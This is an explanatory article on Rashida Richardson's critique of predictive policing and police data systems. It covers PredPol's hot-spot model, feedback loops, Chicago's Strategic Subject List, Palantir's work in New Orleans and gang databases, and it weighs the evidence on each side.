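# Rashida Richardson on predictive policing and police surveillance technology

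## Richardson's work and the argument about police data

Rashida Richardson is an American lawyer and policy researcher who studies how governments, especially police departments, use data and software. Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. She argues that these forecasts inherit the faults of the policing that produced the data. She makes this argument most fully in a 2019 law review article written with two colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University.

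Richardson came to the subject as both a lobbyist and a scholar. According to her published CV, she was legislative counsel at the New York Civil Liberties Union from January 2015 to April 2018, where she drafted bills on surveillance and other subjects, and then directed policy research at AI Now until October 2020. She spent the following year as a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a policy foundation in Washington, and a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School. In July 2021 she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. From February 2022 to April 2023 she advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, and then was senior counsel for AI at Mastercard until December 2025. Since March 2026 she has been a senior adviser on technology in the New York City Mayor's Office. Most of her statements on policing date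 from her time at AI Now and the years just after it, and don't necessarily reflect the positions of her later employers.

### The 2019 thesis

Predictive policing can be person-based or place-based. Chicago's police, for example, kept a person-based list that scored people by their risk of involvement in gun violence. PredPol, a widely used place-based commercial product, divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and marks the ones where a crime such as car theft is most likely during the next shift. People often consider place-based prediction more neutral because it doesn't name anyone.

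Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, argue that when a department has policed unlawfully or with racial bias, its records reflect the misconduct, and forecasting systems that use those records cannot escape it. They call such records "dirty data". Data miners already used the phrase for missing or wrong entries; the article extends it to arrests on planted evidence, crime statistics manipulated for political effect, and records distorted by individual or social bias. They looked for places where predictive policing overlapped in time with a federal investigation, a court settlement or a similar finding of police misconduct. They found thirteen, and in nine of these the tainted data was available to the forecasting system. They concede that secrecy about the software made it hard to trace particular records into particular forecasts, so the article mostly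 establishes a risk. They report strong evidence of actual use only for Chicago.

The wider argument has four steps:

1. Police records show what police did as well as what crime occurred.
2. Forecasting software learns from those records.
3. The forecasts direct police attention.
4. That attention produces new records, which seem to confirm the forecasts.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step. The US Department of Justice has estimated that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. In New York, more than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Richardson and colleagues conclude from examples like these that evidence of bias in one part of a department's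 data should count against all of it, because several kinds of manipulation can overlap in ways no statistical filter will separate. That seems too hasty as a general rule, since officers who plant drugs have not necessarily made up burglary reports. But evidence of bias does put the burden of checking the data on the department and the vendor, and Richardson and colleagues found few signs that either had done much.

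PredPol's published formula makes the second step easy to see. As Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, sets it out, the expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds risk that depends on θ and fades at speed ω. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. The formula's only data about a square are the crimes recorded there. The squares with the highest λ go on the patrol map.

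### A feedback loop in numbers

The third and fourth steps make a feedback loop. In an invented example, areas A and B each have 100 crimes a month, but the department, out of habit, keeps six of its ten patrols in A and four in B. Each patrol uncovers five crimes a month, so the records show 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, and software using those records would estimate A's share of crime at 60 percent. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the estimate, A gets six again and the next month's records look the same. The error doesn't grow, but it persists because the records never show that the two areas have equal crime.

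If the department instead moves one patrol each month to whichever area has more recorded crime, A's count climbs from 30 to 35, 40, 45 and 50. B's falls to zero by the fifth month, while its true crime stays at 100. Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied this kind of feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, one officer chooses between two regions each day, with odds set by the current counts.

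If residents also report 40 crimes a month in each area, none of which the patrols would have found, the result changes. Starting again with six patrols in A and four in B, the department records 70 crimes in A and 60 in B, and A's share of recorded crime drops to 54 percent. If patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, that share returns to about half within a few months. Reports that the patrols did not generate bring the recorded shares closer to the true ones, but only if people in both areas report at the same rate. If B's residents report 20 crimes instead of 40, A ends up with two thirds of the patrols, even if the department started with an even split.

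### Calls from the public

PredPol has answered the dirty data charge by saying that it relies on victims' reports and leaves out drug offenses and traffic citations, where officers have the most discretion. It also says it uses no data on race. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, quoted the company as saying that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in rival systems. Developers also had a fair complaint about the best-known simulation of a feedback loop, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. It ran a PredPol-style model on drug arrests from Oakland, but PredPol says it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests.

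Richardson doesn't accept that reports from the public provide clean data. The officer who responds, she argues, decides whether to arrest anyone and whether to record the event as a crime, an infraction or nothing. In *Predictive policing algorithms are racist. They need to be dismantled*, a July 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, she points out that a call doesn't prove that a crime took place. Once the call becomes a reason to send police to a neighborhood, she says, the technology can "legitimize discriminatory policing". She also accuses policymakers of "tactical ignorance", citing as an example the New York Police Department, which was negotiating settlements over racially biased practices while treating the data from those practices as fit to use.

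Richardson's favorite example is 311, New York's line for non-emergency complaints. In *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing*, a 2019 piece for Wesleyan University's magazine, she says that 311 calls jump when richer and whiter residents move into a neighborhood. The neighborhood may have become noisier, or the newcomers may have different expectations and prefer calling to talking to the people next door. She relies on a study from the Community Service Society of New York, which found that summonses and arrests were three times more likely in lower-income communities of color with the largest influxes of white residents than in neighborhoods without such an influx. The study didn't record who was arrested, and Richardson acknowledges that she is presuming longtime residents were most affected.

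Noise complaints differ greatly from burglary reports, so the example is a weak objection to a system that forecasts only burglary. It is a stronger objection to HunchLab, a rival product whose maker signed a contract with the New York police in 2015. According to its guide, HunchLab tended to use calls for service for "quality of life" offenses because such calls have no enforcement bias. That may be true, but the calls can still reflect callers' bias. The 2019 article acknowledges in a footnote that the size of this bias across American cities was still an open question.

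### Segregation

Richardson's later work turns from the accuracy of police records to the effects of segregation. She published "Racial Segregation and the Data-Driven Society" in a Berkeley law journal in 2022 and applied its argument to policing in *Segregation and Place-Based Predictive Policing*, a set of slides for the National Academies, which advises the US government on science. In the slides, she argues that centuries of segregation have tied race to location in the United States, so most data about a place is also, indirectly, data about race. Leaving race out of the software therefore removes very little racial information. She gives redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages to Black neighborhoods, as the mechanism. In her account, it concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white areas, which police then targeted. The resulting data justified more policing, which deepened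 the disadvantage.

The Markup analyzed 5.9 million of PredPol's predictions and found the pattern Richardson describes. It also found that the company's co-founders had known of the problem. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that if Indianapolis had used their algorithm, it would have targeted Black and Latino residents up to 400 percent more than white residents. They also described a fairer version that was less accurate than the original but still potentially more accurate than maps drawn by people.

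This objection differs from the one about dirty data, and better records would not answer it. If every burglary in a city were reported and filed correctly, segregation would still shape where burglaries cluster, and patrols would still go there. The objection is to responding to concentrated disadvantage with police, and Richardson says as much in the Wesleyan piece, where she suggests that public money might do more for safety if spent on social services. One difficulty with this position is that the burglary victims live in the same areas.

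### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on the vendors' side comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest data from a randomized trial in three divisions of the city's police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. The map was chosen at random each day from one drawn by an algorithm and one drawn by a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

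The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had picked places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5 percent versus 14.9 percent).

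So replacing an analyst with this algorithm, for these crimes and over some months, had no detectable effect on the racial mix of arrests. This counts against the idea that an algorithm must make things worse, but it is much weaker evidence about Richardson's claim. If the department's records already overrepresent Black and Latino neighborhoods, an analyst who works from them will produce a map with the same bias, and the two maps could match while both are biased. The study didn't compare either map with patrols that had no map. The two conditions also alternated on the same streets, so the analyst could presumably see anything officers had recorded on an algorithm day by the next morning, and a feedback loop would have affected both conditions. The adjustment for crime also uses reported crime, which is the measure in dispute.

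Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their analysis doesn't show whether arrests are themselves systemically biased, and that it could have missed a rise in stops and searches. They would also be pessimistic about systems that use arrests, discretionary offenses or personal information, which covers most person-based lists. But they ask whether police with an accurate forecast would be negligent to ignore it for fear of bias, and anyone making the segregation argument needs to answer that question. Researchers with ties to PredPol wrote the study.

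### Unequal reporting, and newer tests

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) addressed the weak point in the vendors' reply in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Their simulation left out arrests and patrols, so the crime data came only from victims' reports. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others. They then simulated six years of crime based on the survey, trained a PredPol-style model on the reported crimes, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day.

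In Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted on average 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it predicted 126.1 percent. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. Correcting the forecasts with each district's known reporting rate improved the totals, but the corrected forecasts often placed hot spots in the wrong cells.

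Richardson is right, then, that victims' reports can skew a forecast even if officers do nothing to distort it. The 2019 article cites research suggesting that people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. If so, a system based on reports would send too few patrols to heavily policed neighborhoods. American evidence does not settle the direction of the skew, however. Akpinar and colleagues cite one study in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, 44 percent. Unequal reporting makes the forecast unreliable, and it may leave some areas overpoliced and others underprotected.

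The fourth step of the argument, that patrols generate confirming records, also depends on the type of crime. In a trial in Pittsburgh, some 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests, hardly enough to create a feedback loop. Jabri got closer to the comparison that Los Angeles lacked. In November 2019, an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to its PredPol forecasts. This pushed some boxes off the officers' maps, but the software kept computing them, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without a patrol instruction. Serious crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 patrolled boxes. For those offenses, patrols lead to fewer records, which reverses the loop. Reported traffic incidents seem to have risen. The gap between Black and white arrests widened for traffic incidents and also for serious violent crime, in the latter case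 because arrests of white people fell.

The most direct recent test is a simulation of Baltimore by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. It compared a PredPol-style model with ordinary hot spot mapping, which looks for dense clusters of past crime, over 300 simulated days. The PredPol-style model was the most accurate in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking could change over a longer run. In some scenarios the bias drifted toward overpolicing white neighborhoods, which neither side of this debate had given reason to expect.

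The study has a major limitation for Richardson's purposes because it treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true ones and gives each the same 40 percent chance of being reported, wherever it happens. Baltimore is one of the thirteen jurisdictions in the 2019 article, which opens with the city's falsified police reports and planted evidence. The simulation can rank two ways of using the city's records, but it can't test whether those records are sound enough to use.

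*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), a paper from November, tries to audit the records by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flagging areas that stand out. A city still needs to ask victims directly to estimate how much crime is missing from the records and, going by the Bogotá results, it needs to ask enough of them in every square on the map.

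## Lists that rank people: Chicago and New Orleans

Chicago and New Orleans tried to identify the people most likely to shoot someone or get shot, whereas PredPol's maps directed officers to places. Richardson and colleagues made both cities case studies in their 2019 article.

Both programs drew on the work of the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who found that a small share of a city's residents account for much of its gun violence, and that the people most likely to be shot closely resemble those most likely to shoot someone. *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (The Lens, 2018) reports that in 2013 he compared gun violence to cholera and HIV, which people catch through contact with someone infected. He concluded that cities should give up mass arrests and stop-and-frisk and instead reach specific people, as health workers do when they give clean needles to drug users.

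### How Chicago scored people

Chicago's police created the Strategic Subject List with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The program received $3.8 million in federal grants and went through six versions, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

The first version, from 2012, counted a person's links to murder victims. If police arrested Ann and Ben together and someone later killed Ben, Ann had a first-degree link. If police had instead arrested Ann with Carl, and Carl with Ben, she had a second-degree link. The model added up these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public, so the developers capped the score at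 "500+".

By 2016 the department was using version 5, which had dropped the links in favor of a person's own record. Its inputs were:

- how often the person had been the victim of a shooting, or of an aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation
- the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime
- age at the latest arrest

The score ran from 1 to 500 and represented a person's risk of being involved in a shooting over the next 18 months, without distinguishing between victims and offenders.

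The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the data, with names removed, in 2017 after a legal fight. In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the research group Upturn, Posadas (2017) counted 398,684 people on the list. Of these, 287,404 (72 percent) scored above 250, the level at which a police spokesman said people came onto the department's radar. Flagging that many people gives officers little help in choosing whom to visit. Posadas also found that age alone accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores.

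Posadas was probably wrong to report that 126,904 people on the list had never been arrested or been a crime victim, a claim Richardson and colleagues repeat. The inspector general, whose staff could see the department's internal dashboards, found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest in the four years before the calculation. That fits the inputs better, since one of them was age at latest arrest, which a person with no arrests doesn't have. Posadas's figure may be due to arrests missing from the released file. But the inspector general's finding points to another flaw. The tool was meant to find future victims, yet it could score someone whose only arrest was for speeding and not a gunshot victim who had never been arrested.

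### What the police did with the scores

The department's best-known use of the scores was the "custom notification", a home visit in which police, community members and service workers warned a person of the danger and offered help. Scores could also help determine who faced tougher prosecution under a program for repeat offenders, and the city used them in its gang strategy. Richardson and colleagues point out that, in its order on custom notifications, the department told officers to seek "the highest possible charges" if someone who had received one was arrested again. They also cite press reports that in 2016 police attempted 1,024 notifications and completed 558, and that 26 people came to a group meeting. In four gang raids over six months of that year, police arrested 280 people who had scores.

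The inspector general found that any officer could look up the scores, and that many misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but according to the department's own data, 16.3 percent were confirmed gang members. Senior staff said that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did, and prosecutors sometimes received scores. Posadas had said the scores were recalculated daily, but the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019.

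The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. It had made no plan to pay for the model after the grant, and by August it still hadn't received the algorithm from its university partner.

### The RAND evaluation

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the list for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. It wouldn't assign people to the list at random, so the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a murder victim. They could do this because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some districts had few very high scorers and listed people with lower scores, and staff left some high scorers off. The researchers weighted the comparison group to match the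 listed people on age, race, arrests and police contacts, and adjusted for the remaining differences in risk.

Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. Citywide, homicides fell by about four a month after the list was introduced, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested false starting dates in earlier months. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

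The police said the extra arrests happened because they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The first version estimated only the risk of being murdered, so the department was treating people it had identified as potential victims as suspects. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the list had caused more shootings, but they couldn't rule it out.

They also doubted that the pilot had a prevention strategy. District commanders received no specific instructions, and most told officers to make contact with people on the list. In more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned it. The null result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-run program could achieve.

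The Chicago Police Department (2016) objected, in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review*, that RAND had studied an obsolete version and tested the intervention, not the model. The second point is correct, so Richardson and colleagues are wrong to call the work a "validation study". The department also said that version 5 was more than three times as accurate. The developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the pilot, 6.8 percent of those listed were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one within a year. That would be a large improvement even allowing for the longer period, but it rests on the developers' own figures. The inspector general found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 through 5.

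### From misconduct to scores in Chicago

Richardson and colleagues argue that Chicago's policing was unlawful, that records of that policing entered the list, and that the scores were biased as a result.

The unlawful policing is well documented. The Justice Department reviewed Chicago police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. It also found that video or other evidence contradicted some officers' reports, and that some of these reports had led to false arrests and convictions. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois concluded that many of the Chicago police's street stops were unlawful and that the stops disproportionately affected Black residents. The police used the list for most of this period.

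There is also good evidence that such records entered the list. The city published the inputs, and most of them came from arrests. The inspector general confirmed that an arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Nobody has traced a particular false arrest to a particular score. The article's abstract says that dirty data "was ingested directly" into the system, but the body reports only "strong evidence to suggest" this. Street stops were not an input, so an unlawful stop could affect a score only if it led to an arrest.

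The claim that the scores were biased is an inference. Richardson and colleagues cite a finding that 56 percent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score, and they note that the federal investigation and the ACLU had identified the same group as a target of unlawful policing. The inspector general adds that the demographics of people with scores matched those of people arrested. Because an arrest put a person on the list, biased arrests would have made its membership biased. But if age explains most of the score, the number of arrests had much less influence on how high a person ranked.

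In the pilot, Black people made up 77 percent of the 426 people listed and 77.5 percent of the larger group with links to murder victims. Choosing the 426 did not raise the Black share, although biased arrests could already have shaped the larger group. A proper test would check whether Black people later became shooting victims less often than white people with the same score. Neither the 2019 article nor the two evaluations included that comparison.

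### Palantir in New Orleans

In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement giving New Orleans free use of Gotham, Palantir's data analysis platform. The CIA's venture capital arm had helped fund Palantir. The nonprofit newsroom Type Investigations and the technology site The Verge jointly revealed the program six years later.

The software linked databases that the police had kept separate. An analyst could enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a license plate and see connected people, cars, weapons and addresses. The sources included police reports, calls for service, gang and probation records, ballistics, jail phone calls and field interview cards, which officers filled out after encounters even when they made no arrest. The police chief, Ronal Serpas, had made the cards a measure of officers' performance, and officers completed more than 70,000 of them in 2011 and 2012.

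Analysts traced the connections of every shooting victim from 2011 through 2013 and produced a list of about 3,900 people, around 1 percent of the city's population. Jeff Asher, the lead analyst, told a Palantir conference in 2014 that the method could identify 30 to 40 percent of shooting victims.

Accounts differ on how much the police relied on the list. Type Investigations reported that they used it to choose people for "call-ins", meetings that combined offers of help with threats of prosecution. Serpas said that the software had also helped identify gang members. Asher played down its importance in *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*, a newspaper report carried by Government Technology. In this account, Gotham was mainly a faster way to search existing records, detectives still had to find evidence, and the groundwork for the main racketeering cases predated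 Asher's arrival in August 2013. One former analyst said that little was done with the risk assessments. But The Lens reported that a presentation Asher co-wrote called the software an "integral part of the investigative process". Both descriptions may be slanted, since the presentation promoted the program and Asher's comments in the newspaper report answered its critics.

Palantir's narrower defense was that it did no bulk collection of social media and used no machine learning or statistical models, according to *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* (Stanley, 2018), written for the national ACLU. The company's emails show some caution. In 2016 another city analyst, who had ranked gang members in a spreadsheet, asked about scoring people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at Palantir, objected that a score would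 give a "veneer of quantitative certainty" and cited the criticism of Chicago's list.

The city council didn't know about the program because it never had to vote on it. Palantir donated its work, so the council had no purchase or budget line to approve, and it has no authority over police contracts in any case. Stanley points out that the program wasn't strictly secret, since Palantir and city officials sometimes discussed it in public and he had heard a presentation on it himself. But council members couldn't reasonably be expected to follow data conferences.

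Defense lawyers hadn't heard of it either. Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering, argued in court that prosecutors should have disclosed any Palantir analysis of his alleged gang ties. The district attorney's spokesman said the software had played "no role whatsoever" in the case. But Hickerson's lawyer said one of the prosecutors admitted at a hearing to being an "end user" of the system.

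Richardson and colleagues write that the city cancelled the contract after a public backlash. More precisely, the agreement expired on February 21, 2018, about a week before the story appeared, and the mayor's office said in mid-March that it would not renew, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). The office said that the police no longer used the software day to day, and the last analyst assigned to it had left in January. But the city had renewed three times before, so the publicity may have been the reason it did not do so again. The city council banned predictive policing in December 2020, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

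### From misconduct to the list in New Orleans

The Justice Department documented unlawful policing even more directly in its 2011 report on New Orleans than in its report on Chicago. It found unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and excessive force. It said the racial disparity in youth arrests in 2009 was too large to be plausibly explained by crime rates alone. It also criticized policies that encouraged officers to collect unwarranted information through field interviews.

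Officials' slides show that field interview cards and police reports went into Gotham. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned this data after the federal report. They infer that the analysts used records from the worst period, 2005 to 2011, among others. This seems likely, but it is less certain than Chicago's use of arrest data, because Chicago published a list of inputs.

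Richardson and colleagues have weaker evidence that the output was biased. According to city documents, the victims and perpetrators the system identified were "overwhelmingly young, African American, male, undereducated, and underemployed", and police had disproportionately targeted the same population. They concede that there could be "additional or alternative explanations", and claim only that the scale of the misconduct suggests "some level of attribution". The obvious alternative is that shootings did mostly involve young Black men, in which case an accurate list would look the same. The method also started from people who had been shot, and police have far less discretion over who counts as a shooting victim than over whom they stop. Bias more likely entered at the next step, when analysts used field interview cards to decide who was connected to the victim.

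### Lists as a way to offer help

The strongest defense of these lists is that they can direct help to people in danger. In remarks quoted by Upturn, Miles Wernick, who worked on Chicago's model, compared it to the medical research that identified smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. Palantir's *NOLA Murder Reduction*, a promotional paper, describes people "who may benefit from specialized intervention". If the intervention is a job offer, a false alarm does little harm, while someone the list misses may die. Saunders and colleagues note that false alarms are a much bigger problem when the response is invasive.

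In practice, New Orleans provided little help. Of the 308 people who attended call-ins between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training, nine completed paid work experience and 32 found work at some point through referrals. Fifty were later detained. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in 16 months. Homicides fell across the city after the call-ins began, but an evaluation found no significant drop in the Central City neighborhoods the program targeted. Papachristos has objected to police using his research in this way and wants cities to treat people at high risk as victims.

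Richardson questions whether a city should spend money on a list at all. In the Wesleyan piece, she says officials should first ask what problem they are trying to solve and whether the technology solves it. She suggests spending on social services that research has shown to work instead, and wants officials to ask residents how to spend a limited budget. The record in both cities supports her doubts, since each built a list without securing much help for the people on it. But a limited budget is also a reason to have a list, because a city that can't help everyone has to decide whom to help first. She doesn't name the services or say how a city should choose who gets them.

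New Orleans considered combining the two ideas. In 2018 a council advising Landrieu's successor, LaToya Cantrell, was planning a new list of about 2,000 people. Papachristos would design the method, and social services would replace law enforcement. The Lens found it unclear whether anything would stop the police from using the names. Papachristos suggested holding meetings with residents before the work began, and one adviser replied that this sounded like "a potentially VERY time intensive and painful process".

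## Gang databases as a form of prediction

In early 2020, soon after news broke that Chicago's police had dropped the Strategic Subject List, the department announced plans for a new gang database. Richardson and Amba Kak, then director of global policy at AI Now, thought critics of predictive policing were overlooking gang databases, an older technology. In their Slate article that September, *It's Time for a Reckoning About This Foundational Piece of Police Technology*, they argue that these databases do much the same job as predictive software and deserve the same scrutiny.

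Police use investigative databases to solve past crimes and criminal intelligence databases to list people to watch because they might commit one. Gang membership is not in itself a crime in the United States, so an entry in a gang database is in effect a forecast made by an officer instead of a formula. The entry can also start the same kind of feedback loop as a patrol map.

Richardson and Kak ask how a gang label that leads a judge to deny bail differs from a biased risk score that does the same. There is little difference for the defendant, but the label is harder to check because it doesn't forecast a specific event within a set period. Chicago's scores did, so anyone with the data could later count how often they were right.

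### How people get into the database

New York's police call theirs the Criminal Group Database. A 2020 letter from civil rights groups and scholars, which Human Rights Watch (2020) published, sets out the entry rules as police officials had described them to the City Council. Officers could add a person in three ways:

- The person admitted membership, either to police or in social media posts.
- Two "independent and reliable sources" identified the person as a member.
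- The person met two of six indicators: frequent presence at a known gang location, gang-related documents, association with known members, posts showing the person with known members and gang paraphernalia, gang scars or tattoos, and frequent use of a gang's colors and hand signs.

A specialist officer made the recommendation in writing and a gang squad supervisor approved it. But a teenager could meet two indicators without doing anything, just by living in a housing project where a gang gathered and having a cousin who belonged to it. Admissions on social media are also unreliable. The letter describes a young man who borrowed a gun from a cousin and posted photos of himself holding it in various rooms so that people would think he was always armed. He had taken all the pictures within five minutes. Police have also treated emojis as admissions, according to Amsterdam News' *Why Black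 and Brown people wind up on NYPD gang database* (2025).

The definitions of gangs and crews are also loose. Internal police presentations defined a "crew" as "a group of people associated or classed together", which doesn't require any criminal activity. Richardson and Kak (2022) report in *Suspect Development Systems* that only fifteen states define a gang member in statute. Most states require at least three people for a gang, some require five and some give no number. Street gangs change members and often have no leaders, so a strict definition would miss some violent groups. But a flexible definition also lets police choose which groups to record. The New York police confirmed in 2019 that the Proud Boys, a far-right group with a history of violence, were not in their gang database.

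Richardson and Kak say that police often share gang labels with prosecutors, judges, jails, schools, public housing authorities, immigration agencies and employers. The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where the city's inspector general found that the police had shared gang information with more than 500 outside agencies. New York's police say that only their own staff can open the database and that they don't pass its contents to the housing authority, or to immigration officials for use in deportations, but they have admitted that they sometimes tell prosecutors about a person's gang classification.

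In one example, Richardson and Kak claim more than the evidence supports. They write that a young man from Harlem spent 19 months in jail because police used a gang database and social media monitoring. The coalition letter discusses what appears to be the same case and says it is unclear whether the social media evidence reached prosecutors through the database.

When the coalition wrote, New York did not notify people that they were listed or give them a way to challenge an entry. California did both, but only 24 people successfully petitioned to be removed from its statewide database, CalGang, in the two years ending in October 2019.

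### Race, a harm score and an invented gang

In the Slate article, Richardson and Kak report that 99 percent of the people in New York's database were Black or Latino. They also say that young Black men made up 78 percent of London's Gangs Matrix but accounted for only 27 percent of youth violence.

The London comparison is more informative because it compares the list with a measure of violence, though youth violence is not the same as gang violence. When defenders of New York's database make a similar comparison, the disparity almost disappears. According to *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts*, an essay in the policy journal Vital City, 65 percent of the city's shooting suspects in 2024 were Black and 33 percent Hispanic, with similar figures for victims. In 2019 the database was 66 percent Black and 31.7 percent Latino.

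So the 99 percent figure doesn't prove bias by itself, but the match doesn't prove that police listed the right people. If they had picked names at random from young men in the neighborhoods with the most shootings, the percentages might have looked about the same. Police can also miss many gang members while listing people who aren't in gangs. The Conversation's *Is gang activity on the rise?* (2018) cites a study in which twice as many juveniles said they were in gangs as appeared in police records.

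London's police launched the Matrix in 2012, after riots that the government blamed on gangs, although 81 percent of those arrested had no identified gang link. It listed 3,000 to 4,000 people at a time and gave each a "harm score" of red, amber or green, based on arrests, convictions and police intelligence about violence or weapons. According to some accounts, the score counted a person's crimes over three years and gave more weight to serious and recent ones, but the police did not disclose the formula. They ranked the scores within each borough and prioritized the top ten. Richardson and Kak use the Matrix to argue against a sharp line between databases and algorithms, and it supports their argument because it was both a gang database and a risk-scoring program. The police have since replaced it.

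In October 2020, Phoenix police arrested a small group of people who had marched against police violence, dressed in black and carrying black umbrellas. The protesters were then listed in the state gang database, without any scoring, as members of "ACAB", supposedly an extremist gang with violent tendencies. Local journalists revealed that no such gang existed. Police and prosecutors had made it up from the chant "All Cops Are Bastards". The case shows that the database's controls didn't stop officials from entering an entire fictional gang, though one case can't show how often this happens.

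### Suspect development systems

In the 2022 article, Richardson and Kak propose a category that covers both gang databases and predictive software. A "suspect development system" has three elements:

1. A government or private body uses information technology.
2. It does so to manage a vague or often immeasurable social risk, such as violence or corruption, based on presumed or real social conditions.
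3. The system subjects targeted people or groups to greater suspicion, different treatment, and more punitive and exclusionary outcomes.

The technology can be very simple. Indian police stations keep paper registers of "bad characters" and "history sheeters", many of whom have no criminal record. In one case, police listed a woman for surveillance partly because she was unmarried and "always found fashionably dressed without any income".

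A gang database has all three elements. The Strategic Subject List has the first, and it has the third because Chicago's police used it to look for suspects and to seek tougher charges. It is less clear whether the list has the second, because involvement in a shooting is a specific event and the developers measured how often it occurred. Richardson and Kak still count predictive policing as a clear example, which the word "often" allows. If a city used the same software and scores only to offer people jobs, the third element would be missing.

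Richardson and Kak say that driver's license databases fall outside the definition. These databases manage a fairly specific risk, and an entry gives a person permission to drive instead of attracting suspicion. But Richardson and Kak do include databases that harm people by leaving them out, such as national identity systems that people need to get food rations. So if a state refused licenses to undocumented immigrants and police treated the lack of a license as grounds for suspicion, its license database would start to qualify.

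To study these systems, Richardson and Kak look at five groups of features:

- **Technical:** how the system classifies people, links them to one another and scores them.
- **Legal:** the entry criteria, the consequences of an entry and the weakness of legal oversight.
- **Political economy:** who profits, what officials keep secret, and how criminalization supplies cheap labor.
- **Organizational:** what front-line officers do in practice, whatever the written rules say.
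- **Social:** the crises, media coverage and public tips that encourage the system's use.

Los Angeles shows why the organizational features matter. In 2019 the city's police department audited its own use of CalGang for the first time and reported 95 percent compliance with most of the database's policies. Less than a year later, another audit found significant misuse, including false entries, which an audit will not catch if it only checks whether officers filled in the form correctly. The department left the program, and California's attorney general blocked other agencies from using the department's records, which made up nearly a quarter of the database.

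The argument about cheap labor is weaker. Richardson and Kak show that prisoners work for low pay and that a criminal record damages job prospects. But their evidence mostly concerns prisons and policing in general, and it doesn't isolate the effect of databases.

In *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, a summary of the article, Richardson and Kak call the category "deliberately normative". They thus partly accept a possible objection, that a definition that includes punitive outcomes condemns the system before anyone studies it. They argue that terms such as "artificial intelligence" are vague, and that rules built around them leave out simpler systems that do the same harm. They want a name that emphasizes what a system does to people over the technical means it uses.

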